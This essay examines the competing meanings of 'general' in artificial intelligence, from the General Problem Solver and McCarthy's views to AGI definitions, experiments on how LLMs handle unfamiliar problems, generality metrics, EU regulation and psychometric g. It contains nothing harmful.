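# Are Large Language Models Generally Intelligent or Only Non-Specific? The Meanings of "General" in AI

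## How the word "general" came into artificial intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The same LLM can translate a contract, find a bug in a program and suggest possible causes of a rash, although nobody trained it for each task separately. Some researchers call this general intelligence. Others say it shows only that LLMs are non-specific, meaning that people can use them for many tasks. On this view, it remains open how LLMs do those tasks and how they would handle one unlike anything in their training.

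In 2023 a group at Microsoft announced "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's model GPT-4. AGI is a disputed term, most often used for AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people then argued about whether GPT-4's behaviour deserved that name, but hardly disagreed about the behaviour itself. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularized the term, thought it did not. His *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) classed large language models as narrow AI whose scope happens to be wider than any one person's. Whether such models count as AGI therefore depends largely on what "general" means, and people have used the word for quite different things since the 1950s.

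### How developers train an LLM

Training starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, on a huge collection of web pages, books, computer code and other data. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

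Predicting the next word is in one sense as specific a task as playing chess, but doing it well takes more than grammar. A network that reliably completes "the capital of Hungary is" must have learned some geography, and other sentences require arithmetic or a guess at what a character in a story wants.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which may not be helpful. Given a question, it may write four more questions, as though completing an exam paper. Developers address this with instruction training, in which they collect requests with good answers, a far smaller set than the pretraining data, and train the model to predict the answers.

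Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own attempts, and their scores come from people comparing two answers, a second network that imitates such people, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Pretraining comes first because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time, and pretraining provides that initial range of behaviour. In practice, developers repeat and mix the stages.

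Pretraining isn't aimed at any particular task, but reinforcement learning often rewards specific kinds of work, especially programming. The claim that a model wasn't trained for a task is therefore more likely to be true of a pretrained model than of a finished product.

### A general method, then general knowledge

The ambition to build machines that match the range of the human mind is as old as the field. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, forecast that within a "visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

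Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw made much more modest claims for the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they described in a paper in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems using rules of thumb specific to symbolic logic. For GPS they wanted rules of thumb that were not specific to any one subject. They described every problem in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in a proof the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference.

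GPS worked by what the three called means-ends analysis. It compared the object it had with the object it wanted, picked out the most important difference, and looked for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator did not yet apply, GPS created a subgoal of making it apply and worked on that subgoal in the same way. They illustrated the method with a parent who wants to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance, but the car won't start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

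A person still had to give GPS information about each subject. For logic, this meant twelve operators, a list of possible differences ranked by difficulty, and a table showing which operator affects which difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon said this openly, and they called the program "general" only because it separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter. They meant the word to exclude programs like their own Logic Theorist.

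John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made generality the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971, but he could not get it into a form that satisfied him and did not write it up until 1986. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the General Problem Solver (GPS) failed as a general solver because most problems are not a matter of transforming one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to solve problems does not fit into rules for transforming expressions. He credited GPS with being the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the particular domain.

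McCarthy thought AI programs lacked knowledge that serves more than one purpose. His example was MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory tests which bacterium was making a patient ill. MYCIN could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. By contrast, a person who knows that two objects make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a crash, or to conclude from the silence after a squeal of brakes that the cars missed each other. McCarthy wanted a database of such common-sense facts that any program could consult.

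A general database of commonsense knowledge proved very hard to write. An axiom that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet in concrete, and the list has no obvious end. John McCarthy developed logical tools for handling exceptions, but in 1986 he still judged the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

By then the word had acquired a third use, which described the scope of a system's behavior rather than a method or a kind of knowledge. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) used "general intelligent action" to mean intelligence with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, such a system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The definition uses human action as the standard for scope and does not require a machine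 to do anything better than a person.

### Narrow AI and the naming of AGI

Meanwhile, AI researchers were succeeding with systems built for single tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Researchers came to call systems for one task or domain "narrow AI". Goertzel's practical test for narrow AI is whether people have to reprogram or reconfigure a system before it performs as well again when its context or specification changes slightly. McCarthy had similarly complained that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the program, starting with its data structures.

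The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and thinking machines might set off arms races. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

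Computers had already replaced people in many lines of work. But as long as some jobs still needed a person, people would limit the speed of production and warfare, because they get tired and sometimes refuse. Gubrud therefore reserved his term for machines that could take over those remaining jobs.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. About five years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too controversial and asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book and a series of conferences that began in 2006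 spread the phrase.

Goertzel passed over "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a poor description of a system as good at chess as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The editors wanted a word that would exclude single-task systems without calling them weak and without taking a position on Searle's question. They also liked that "general" echoed the g factor, the single statistical dimension that best summarises people's positively correlated scores on different mental tests.

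Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, as calling the label "a pejorative". She thought it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games, though work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

Goertzel himself had doubts about the word "general". He pointed out that no real system will be good at every kind of problem, so a system can only be more or less general. In a paper for the 2010 AGI conference, he gave separate formal definitions of how intelligent a system is and how general its intelligence is.

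### Range and level

That separation did not survive in ordinary use. Two things happened to the term, and they pulled in different directions.

The range of tasks that "general" covers in AI has narrowed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

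The level of intelligence that "AGI" implies, however, rose. In September 2026, just after OpenAI had suggested that AGI was at hand, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea of generality seems to have merged with that of superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who now say AGI mean artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond humans in practically all domains, while others are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

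The essay *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and AGI as two names for one thing. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, dismisses AGI as the dream of a "smarter-than-human machine that can do it all". In the glossary of *Keep the Future Human* (2023), "weak" AGI performs at the level of an average human and "full" AGI performs at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks, so two people could both use the term correctly but mean very different machines.

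Musser objects that a system's level of performance is independent of its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs were broad, though they could barely write a coherent paragraph.

| | Narrow range | Broad range |
|---|---|---|
| Below human level | A beginner's chess program | An early LLM |
| Above human level | A pocket calculator | Superintelligence (no agreed example as of December 2026) |

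Readers who doubt that a calculator belongs in a table about intelligence can substitute AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Humans sit in the right-hand column, somewhere between the two rows. The original complaint against narrow AI was about the column. In the fused sense, AGI means only the bottom right-hand cell, so if someone says that LLMs are general because they handle so many tasks, a listener with that sense in mind will take this as a claim that LLMs outthink everyone.

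"Drift" may slightly oversimplify this history. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required machines to rival or surpass the brain, and his paper went on to discuss an intelligence explosion. Goertzel and his colleagues also expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", but they did not make passing it part of the meaning of "general".

Several researchers have tried to separate the two dimensions again. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues grade systems separately on breadth and depth of performance. A "competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They class AlphaGo as virtuoso but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging"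 AGI, roughly level with an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. They do not specify how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, which is the question that matters most in the dispute over LLMs. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to having only two values for breadth and use five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

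Even a finer grid gives each system one level, though a real system can be at different levels on different tasks. Goertzel avoids the phrase "human-level AGI" for this reason. Software already multiplies long numbers far better than people do, so a machine that matched people at everything else would still be far better at some tasks, and "human-level" would be an odd name for it.

All of this settles only what "general" does not mean. In the argument over LLMs people use it in five senses:

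- Non-specific: people can use one system for many tasks without building it for any one of them.
- A common factor: a single statistical dimension summarises scores on many different tests.
- Learning: the system needs little experience to become good at something new.
- Universality: the system can succeed in any computable environment.
- Human-like range: the system covers the cognitive tasks that people can do.

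## General as non-specific: one system for many tasks

"Non-specific" is a plain description, not a technical term. A system is non-specific if people can use it as it is for many different tasks and its developers did not build it for any one of them. A smartphone fails the second condition because engineers wrote its calculator, camera and map software separately. A pretrained LLM meets both because only the text the user types changes from one task to the next.

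The established term closest to "non-specific" is "generality". According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), AI researchers often use it for flexible systems that are competent at a wide range of tasks in a wide range of settings, and they hope such systems will mirror the adaptability of human thought. "Non-specific" refers only to the range of tasks and doesn't imply that hope.

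### Coverage, transfer and shared capacity

Suppose an LLM does well at five hundred tasks, and nobody trained it for any of them individually. At least three explanations are possible, and all of them could be true of the same model.

A model may be able to do many tasks because of coverage, meaning that the tasks or close relatives of them were in its training data. The web has worked exam papers, contracts beside their translations, and forum threads in which one programmer finds another's bug. There may also be transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another. A model that has read a lot of Spanish may need only a little Portuguese text to learn that language. Or the model may have a shared capacity that many unrelated tasks draw on. The ability to keep track of several conditions at once, for instance, would help with a legal question, a chess problem and a timetable.

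People who call LLMs generally intelligent usually mean that the models have a capacity shared across tasks, or at least that learning transfers a lot between tasks. If training coverage alone explained an LLM's range, the LLM would be closer to a very large collection of narrow skills behind a single text box. Users might not notice the difference until they gave it an unusual task.

The explanations make different predictions. If coverage is the explanation, a model should perform well where training examples are common and poorly where they are rare, and it should do worse when someone alters a familiar problem without making it harder. To test for transfer, a developer can train two copies of a model on the same data, give one extra material on task A, and compare them on task B. If the model has a shared capacity, researchers should be able to raise or lower its scores on unrelated tasks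 together by strengthening or damaging part of it. Correlated scores, from which psychologists derive the g factor, are weaker evidence of a shared capacity, because a developer who collects more data about everything will get better scores on everything, even if each skill is separate.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) applies the damage test and reports that models lose capabilities in a similar order when compressed or otherwise disturbed. This is consistent with a shared capacity but doesn't establish one, since tasks that need more exact computation would probably fail first even if each task used a separate mechanism.

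### Why predicting text produces many abilities

All three explanations start from the same training. Predicting the next word well requires some knowledge of the world, such as the capital of Hungary. Varied text makes the model learn about many subjects, because training penalizes poor predictions in the same way for recipes, scientific reports, love letters and legal threats. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) ask in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* whether there is also something special about language itself.

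Lupyan and his co-authors think language is unusually good training material because its vocabulary contains abstractions that earlier generations had to discover. Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily, and adults without them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a culture that counts. On this account, language is a compressed model of the world as people deal with it. A powerful enough learner recovers part of that model by learning to predict language, including perceptual relationships and causal links that researchers had thought impossible to learn from text.

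Lupyan and colleagues' account requires both broad data and reusable abstractions, so it falls somewhere between coverage and a shared capacity. It predicts that networks trained only on nonlinguistic data should manage the sorts of things animals do but struggle with analogies, other people's beliefs, and the wide range of skills unrelated to survival. The most direct test would be to compare such networks systematically with language-trained ones, but they rely mainly on evidence from humans. Deaf children with no exposure to a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with tasks about what others believe, and people who lose language after a stroke often do worse on nonverbal reasoning tests.

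The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found that the brain's language network is not active during tasks about numbers, actions or other people's beliefs, and concluded that language serves communication and that thought does not depend on it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten reply that grammar and pronunciation become specialised with practice, so an adult brain can keep them separate from abilities that language helped to build. This reply seems reasonable, though it makes the claim about humans harder to test with brain scans. We also can't infer much from it about how far an LLM's reconstructed model of the world extends beyond what people have written about.

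### The argument that generality has already arrived

In 2023, when most researchers were still avoiding the conclusion, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the chatbots of the time were general intelligences. Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow system does one task, or a set of tasks that its engineers fixed in advance, after explicit training on them. Training on several tasks at once does not make it general, because the engineers still chose the tasks.
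2. The leading LLMs are competent at nearly any information task that a human can do, as long as someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result.
3. This includes tasks the designers never thought of, because the models can pick up a task from the prompt. A user describes it, or gives a few examples, and the model continues. The name for this is in-context learning.
4. A well-constructed test is sufficient. If a system passes, it doesn't matter whether it manipulates symbols according to rules of logic, or whether it is conscious.
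5. The models are therefore general, although they have many flaws. ENIAC, finished in 1945, was slow and unreliable and was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The two list five respects in which the models are general: topics, tasks, modalities (text, images, sound), languages and "instructability", their word for the ability to take on a task from a prompt. Broad data could explain most of that list without a shared capacity. Instructability is different, because a description can specify something that no document contains. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They also mention translation between two languages with no example translations between them in the training data, which looks like transfer.

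Still, a new task can be made of familiar parts. The web has many examples of opposites and of spelling, and "equiantonyms" combines the two. In-context learning shows that LLMs can recombine what they have learned at a user's request, which a store of answers could not do. Only experiments can settle how far this ability extends.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves give the main qualification to their fourth premise. We assume that a person who passes a law exam can handle many related questions, but that inference fails for a model tuned to the kinds of question on the exam. They also warn that people readily mistake fluent writing for intelligence. The sufficient test must therefore contain problems that training did not prepare the model for, and these are hard to find when the training data include much of the web.

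Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, rejected the conclusion within days. In Marcus (2023), *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, he compared it to premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not refute the individual premises. Marcus has also said that LLMs "have no actual idea what they are saying or doing". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would ask which test a model fails because of this lack of understanding. If there is none, they regard the complaint as a demand that an intelligent system be built in a particular way, and they reject such demands.

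The first premise also has an awkward consequence for finished products. If developers have used reinforcement learning to train a model for programming, its programming skill is narrow by this standard, even if its other abilities are not.

Agüera y Arcas has since made a stronger claim, telling Musser that language is "AGI-complete". The term seems to come from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. He suggests that a system that has mastered language likewise has the means to do the rest. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since some patients who can no longer speak or understand words still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and Musser adds that they can use other programs for tasks they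 do poorly. Using a chess engine widens what the whole system can do, but the engine supplies the chess ability.

His 2025 book makes a stronger claim. The Poggio Lab at MIT, introducing an interview with him, summarises its thesis as saying that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that LLMs are therefore "the real thing". Anyone who accepts that definition can call LLMs intelligent without running an experiment. But the definition does not settle how wide a range of tasks they can do well, and the argument will not persuade a reader who rejects the definition.

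### What happens when a familiar problem becomes unfamiliar

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes much more of LLMs' generality to the breadth of their training data. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he agrees that LLMs are a more general form of intelligence than earlier AI, and says this came from training on the public web, which has information about almost everything. Once developers had used up the open web, progress became laborious. To make a model good at one programming language or one area of medicine, researchers find or generate text on that subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks repeatedly. People generalise more widely from far less text and practice.

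Some of Ng's examples of failure, such as unreliable use of simple websites, were always likely to become outdated quickly, but his point about method is more durable. If developers fix each weakness by adding data for it, a rising score on many tasks shows that they have covered more tasks. Ng also accepts that there is some real generalisation, though limited, and expects it to keep contributing.

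Several recent experiments test how much of a model's skill remains when the surface details of a task change. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on questions about documents before and after replacing real people, places or figures with fictitious ones. The altered documents still contained the information needed to answer, so a model that relied only on the document should have done equally well on both versions. On reasoning questions whose correct answer changed with the replacement, all nine models did statistically significantly worse. Where the correct answer stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. If unfamiliar names had simply confused the models, scores should have fallen similarly on both sets of questions. Some of the original success therefore seems to have come from remembering facts that happened to agree with the document.

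Other changes alter a problem's text but leave its content alone. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed transformations to the wording of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. A person could easily undo each one, but they break up the text in ways that suit LLMs badly. A model might then fail because it could not decode a problem that it could otherwise have solved. To separate decoding from solving, the researchers also gave models several unaltered problems in one request and scored only the last. The three closed models were more resilient, while all five open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost accuracy. A weakness that varies this much between models is unlikely to be a fixed property of LLMs.

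*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with typing errors. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, its accuracy fell from 95% to 79% with keyboard errors and to 88% with a milder kind of typo. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 88% to 77% and 87%, respectively. GPT-5.4 in its "Thinking" mode, which writes out reasoning before answering, started at nearly the same accuracy and lost more, about 15 points on average with keyboard errors. Each task had only 100 questions, so a one-point difference is a single question and means nothing. The larger drops are real, but a typo can destroy a number or a key word, and people misread garbled questions too, so the test measures reading as well as reasoning.

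Chess allows a more careful version of the comparison, because an engine can judge any position, even one no one has written about. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) sorts positions by how familiar they should be from training data. It scores each move by centipawn loss, which is how much worse the move is than the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, performance improved by about 70% on the most familiar positions, 11% on intermediate ones and 6% on the most novel. When illegal moves were excluded, none of the models the paper calls GPT base models beat random play on the novel positions. Claude and Gemini models showed the same gradient.

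More reasoning helped GPT-5 on familiar and novel positions alike. It helped most on the novel positions in absolute terms and on the familiar ones in relative terms. From the relative gains, the paper infers that written-out reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. To illustrate with invented numbers, a fall in loss from 50 to 20 is a gain of 30 points, or 60%, while a fall from 400 to 300 is a gain of 100 points but only 25%. The paper prefers relative gains because the starting points differ so much. That is defensible, but somebody who cares about how many blunders disappear would see the same data as encouraging evidence of generalisation. The comparison between companies' models also used the lowest reasoning setting available, and people who want a hard problem solved would choose a higher one.

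These experiments make a pure shared capacity implausible for the models they tested, because familiarity still affected accuracy when the logic of the problem stayed the same. They don't support pure coverage either, since models usually kept much of their accuracy after the problems were altered. The newest model in these results is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI released its successor, Astra, in September 2026, so the size of the effects in current models is uncertain.

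Altered problems also provide little evidence about transfer, meaning how training on one kind of task affects performance on another. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on a thousand American bar exam questions and 240 classic puzzles about logic and probability. It correlated the two sets of scores and reported limited transfer. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even a strong correlation between models cannot show whether training on law improved their logic. Showing that would require measuring a model's logic before and after training it on law.

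### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

One response is to stop asking what explains the breadth of LLMs' abilities. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions in how people evaluate LLMs. "Generality" is the aim of doing well across many tasks. "Stability" is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will remain the right test. "Realism" is the belief that a real property, intelligence, explains the success. They want to keep generality and discard the other two.

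They argue against realism mainly on grounds of simplicity. Tasks overlap in what they require, so a model's scores can rise together without a single underlying property, in which case "intelligence" adds nothing to the explanation. They also show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, than on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a problem for the view that puzzle scores should predict popularity, but less of a problem if people sometimes vote for the more pleasant answer.

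They illustrate the point with engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. A third succeeds by optimising average performance over all three sports. But if the demands are incompatible, as stipulated, the third engineer would face the same conflict as the second.

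Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q be the probability distribution of tasks. Generality is defined as the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn from Q. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at summarising and 0.2 at writing proofs. If 70% of its tasks are summaries and the rest are proofs, its generality is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If 70% are proofs, its generality is 0.41. Generality is therefore defined only relative to a choice of Q. Dhar and colleagues recommend a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and point out that averaging over n independent tasks makes the estimate more precise by a factor of about √n.

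An average can hide a lot, as they acknowledge. One model may fail only at hard tasks and another at trivial ones, with the same mean. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty h and plot a curve, ψ(h), of the share that a model solves at each difficulty. From this curve they calculate a spread S, following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. The second measure of generality is 1/S. A model with a small S succeeds on tasks within a compact range of difficulty and fails on harder ones, so users know what to expect.

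A hypothetical model A solves every task of difficulty 0 to 2 and nothing harder. The average difficulty of its successes is 1, S² is 2/3, and S is about 0.82. Model B solves half the tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 4. The average difficulty of its successes is 2, S² is 8/3, and S is about 1.63. The total amount of success, measured as the area under each model's curve, is 2 for both.

| Model | What it solves | Total success | S | 1/S |
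|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything from 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| B | Half of everything from 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| C | Everything from 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 39 |

A counts as twice as general as B. This is understandable, although a mathematician with an open problem might well prefer B, which solves some hard problems that A never will. Model C can do only trivial tasks, yet by this measure it is about thirty times as general as A. A model's generality can also fall when the model improves. If A's reach doubled, so that it solved everything up to difficulty 4, its S would rise to 2.31 and its generality would fall by almost two thirds. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a separate score for capability, such as the total success in the table.

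The curve also doesn't show how Model B's successes are distributed across subjects. The model might solve each problem half the time, or it might solve every problem in half of the subjects and none in the rest. The curve would be the same in both cases, but the model would be non-specific in the ordinary sense only in the first.

A company that knows roughly what tasks it will have can set aside the question of whether a model is intelligent. It can test the model on a sample of those tasks and measure the average score and the spread, without knowing what explains them. The explanation matters once the tasks change. A model that scores well because its training data covered similar tasks will probably do worse on tasks unlike any in that data. The performance of a model that uses a shared capacity across tasks should drop less, but both models could have the same scores today.

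### A ladder and a legal definition

The way computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "general" in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) fits this indifference to causes. They describe a "ladder of generality" on which each rung is "a way of computing that is more flexible, and more general" than the last, as quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki page about the book. Each step up widens the range of things people can get a machine to do without building a new one. A programmable computer is higher on the ladder than a machine wired for one calculation, and a model that takes instructions in English is higher than one that needs separate training for each task.

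No rung of the ladder requires a machine to have a mind. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is currently neither accurate nor useful for thinking about its effects on society. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which are also general-purpose. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell connects the ladder with their view that innovation and adoption are slow because each advance depends on people and institutions as well as computer chips. One could accept the ladder, though, and still expect people to climb it quickly.

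European law uses "general" in a similar way. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which, according to the European Commission, show "significant generality", are capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but excludes models still in research or prototyping. The Act's *Recital 97* says that the definition should rest on "key functional characteristics", meaning what the model can do. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them more simply as models that people can deploy for various purposes.

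"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so officials use a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes about that much computation. The rule can wrongly include or exclude a model. The law firm Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of tasks too narrow for a model to qualify, however much computation its training took, while a smaller model with a wide enough range can qualify. Freshfields also says the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of general-purpose capability. Agüera y Arcas noticed something similar about language, but he also concluded that such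 a model is intelligent.

The Act also has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Lawmakers thus set separate thresholds for the range of tasks a model can perform and for how capable it is.

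## General as a common factor behind test scores

Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning half a century before anyone tried to program it. They used it to describe how test scores correlate across a group of people, rather than how many things each person can do. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He measured how finely people, many of them schoolchildren, could distinguish sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. The scores correlated positively, and Spearman concluded that the tests had a common element, which psychologists now call g.

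Later researchers found the same pattern, called the "positive manifold", in nearly every battery of mental tests. For example, people with larger vocabularies tend to have better memories and spatial skills. The average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers looking for g in LLMs treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for AI, as a test.

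### How one number can summarise many tests

The simplest way to extract a common factor is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives k tests a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between test-takers when the squared weights must add up to 1. Its share of the total variance measures how well one number per test-taker can replace the whole table of scores.

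Suppose every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. The weights are then all equal to 1/√k. The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, which is 1 for each test plus r for each ordered pair. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/k, gives 1 + (k − 1)r, and dividing by the total variance gives the share:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests correlate with one another at r = 0.875, the first component explains (1 + 3.5)/5, or 90%, of the variance. At r = 0.475, a typical human figure, it explains 58% with five tests and 52% with twelve. Even with five completely unrelated tests it would explain 20%, because each of the five components would explain an equal share. The same correlations therefore make a common factor look stronger in a short battery than in a long one.

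Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. It usually gives a lower percentage for the same data, so figures from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### A summary or a cause

The calculation doesn't explain why the tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the first component itself, from psychological g, a real capacity in the test-taker that makes the scores rise and fall together. Psychometric g is routine to compute, but psychologists still dispute the theory that psychological g exists.

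In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use thermometers and economic indexes to illustrate the difference between a common cause of correlated numbers and a summary of them. If several cheap thermometers all give higher readings in the same rooms, the common factor behind the readings is temperature, which causes them. An economic index summarises many correlated numbers, but no company does well because the index is high.

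Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general capacity. In his sampling model, every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. If there are a thousand independent processes and each test uses a random half, two tests will share about 250 of their 500 processes, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to the average correlation between tests in humans. Kovacs and Conway's more recent version, process overlap theory, gives a larger role to executive processes used in many kinds of test, alongside processes specific to one domain.

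Mutualism, which van der Maas developed, explains the correlations by growth. Each ability has its own limit, unrelated to the limits of the others, but abilities help one another develop, as language and reasoning do in children. In the simplest case there are two abilities, and each ends up at its own limit plus a fraction c of the other's final level:

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

If the limits K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally from person to person, the final abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). A modest c of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so we can't tell the two models apart from test scores alone.

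Each theory has critics. Sampling does not easily explain brain injuries that damage one ability and spare the rest, and supporters of g have not agreed on what it is after a century. All three theories have plausible counterparts in LLMs. A capacity shared across tasks would be psychological g. Benchmarks overlap as Thomson's tests do, because almost all of them require reading a question and keeping to a format. If learning to program improves a model's logic during training, that is a kind of mutualism.

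### The factor in 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut the sample to 591 because many of the models were slight variations on one another. The 12 tests they used covered commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and academic knowledge.

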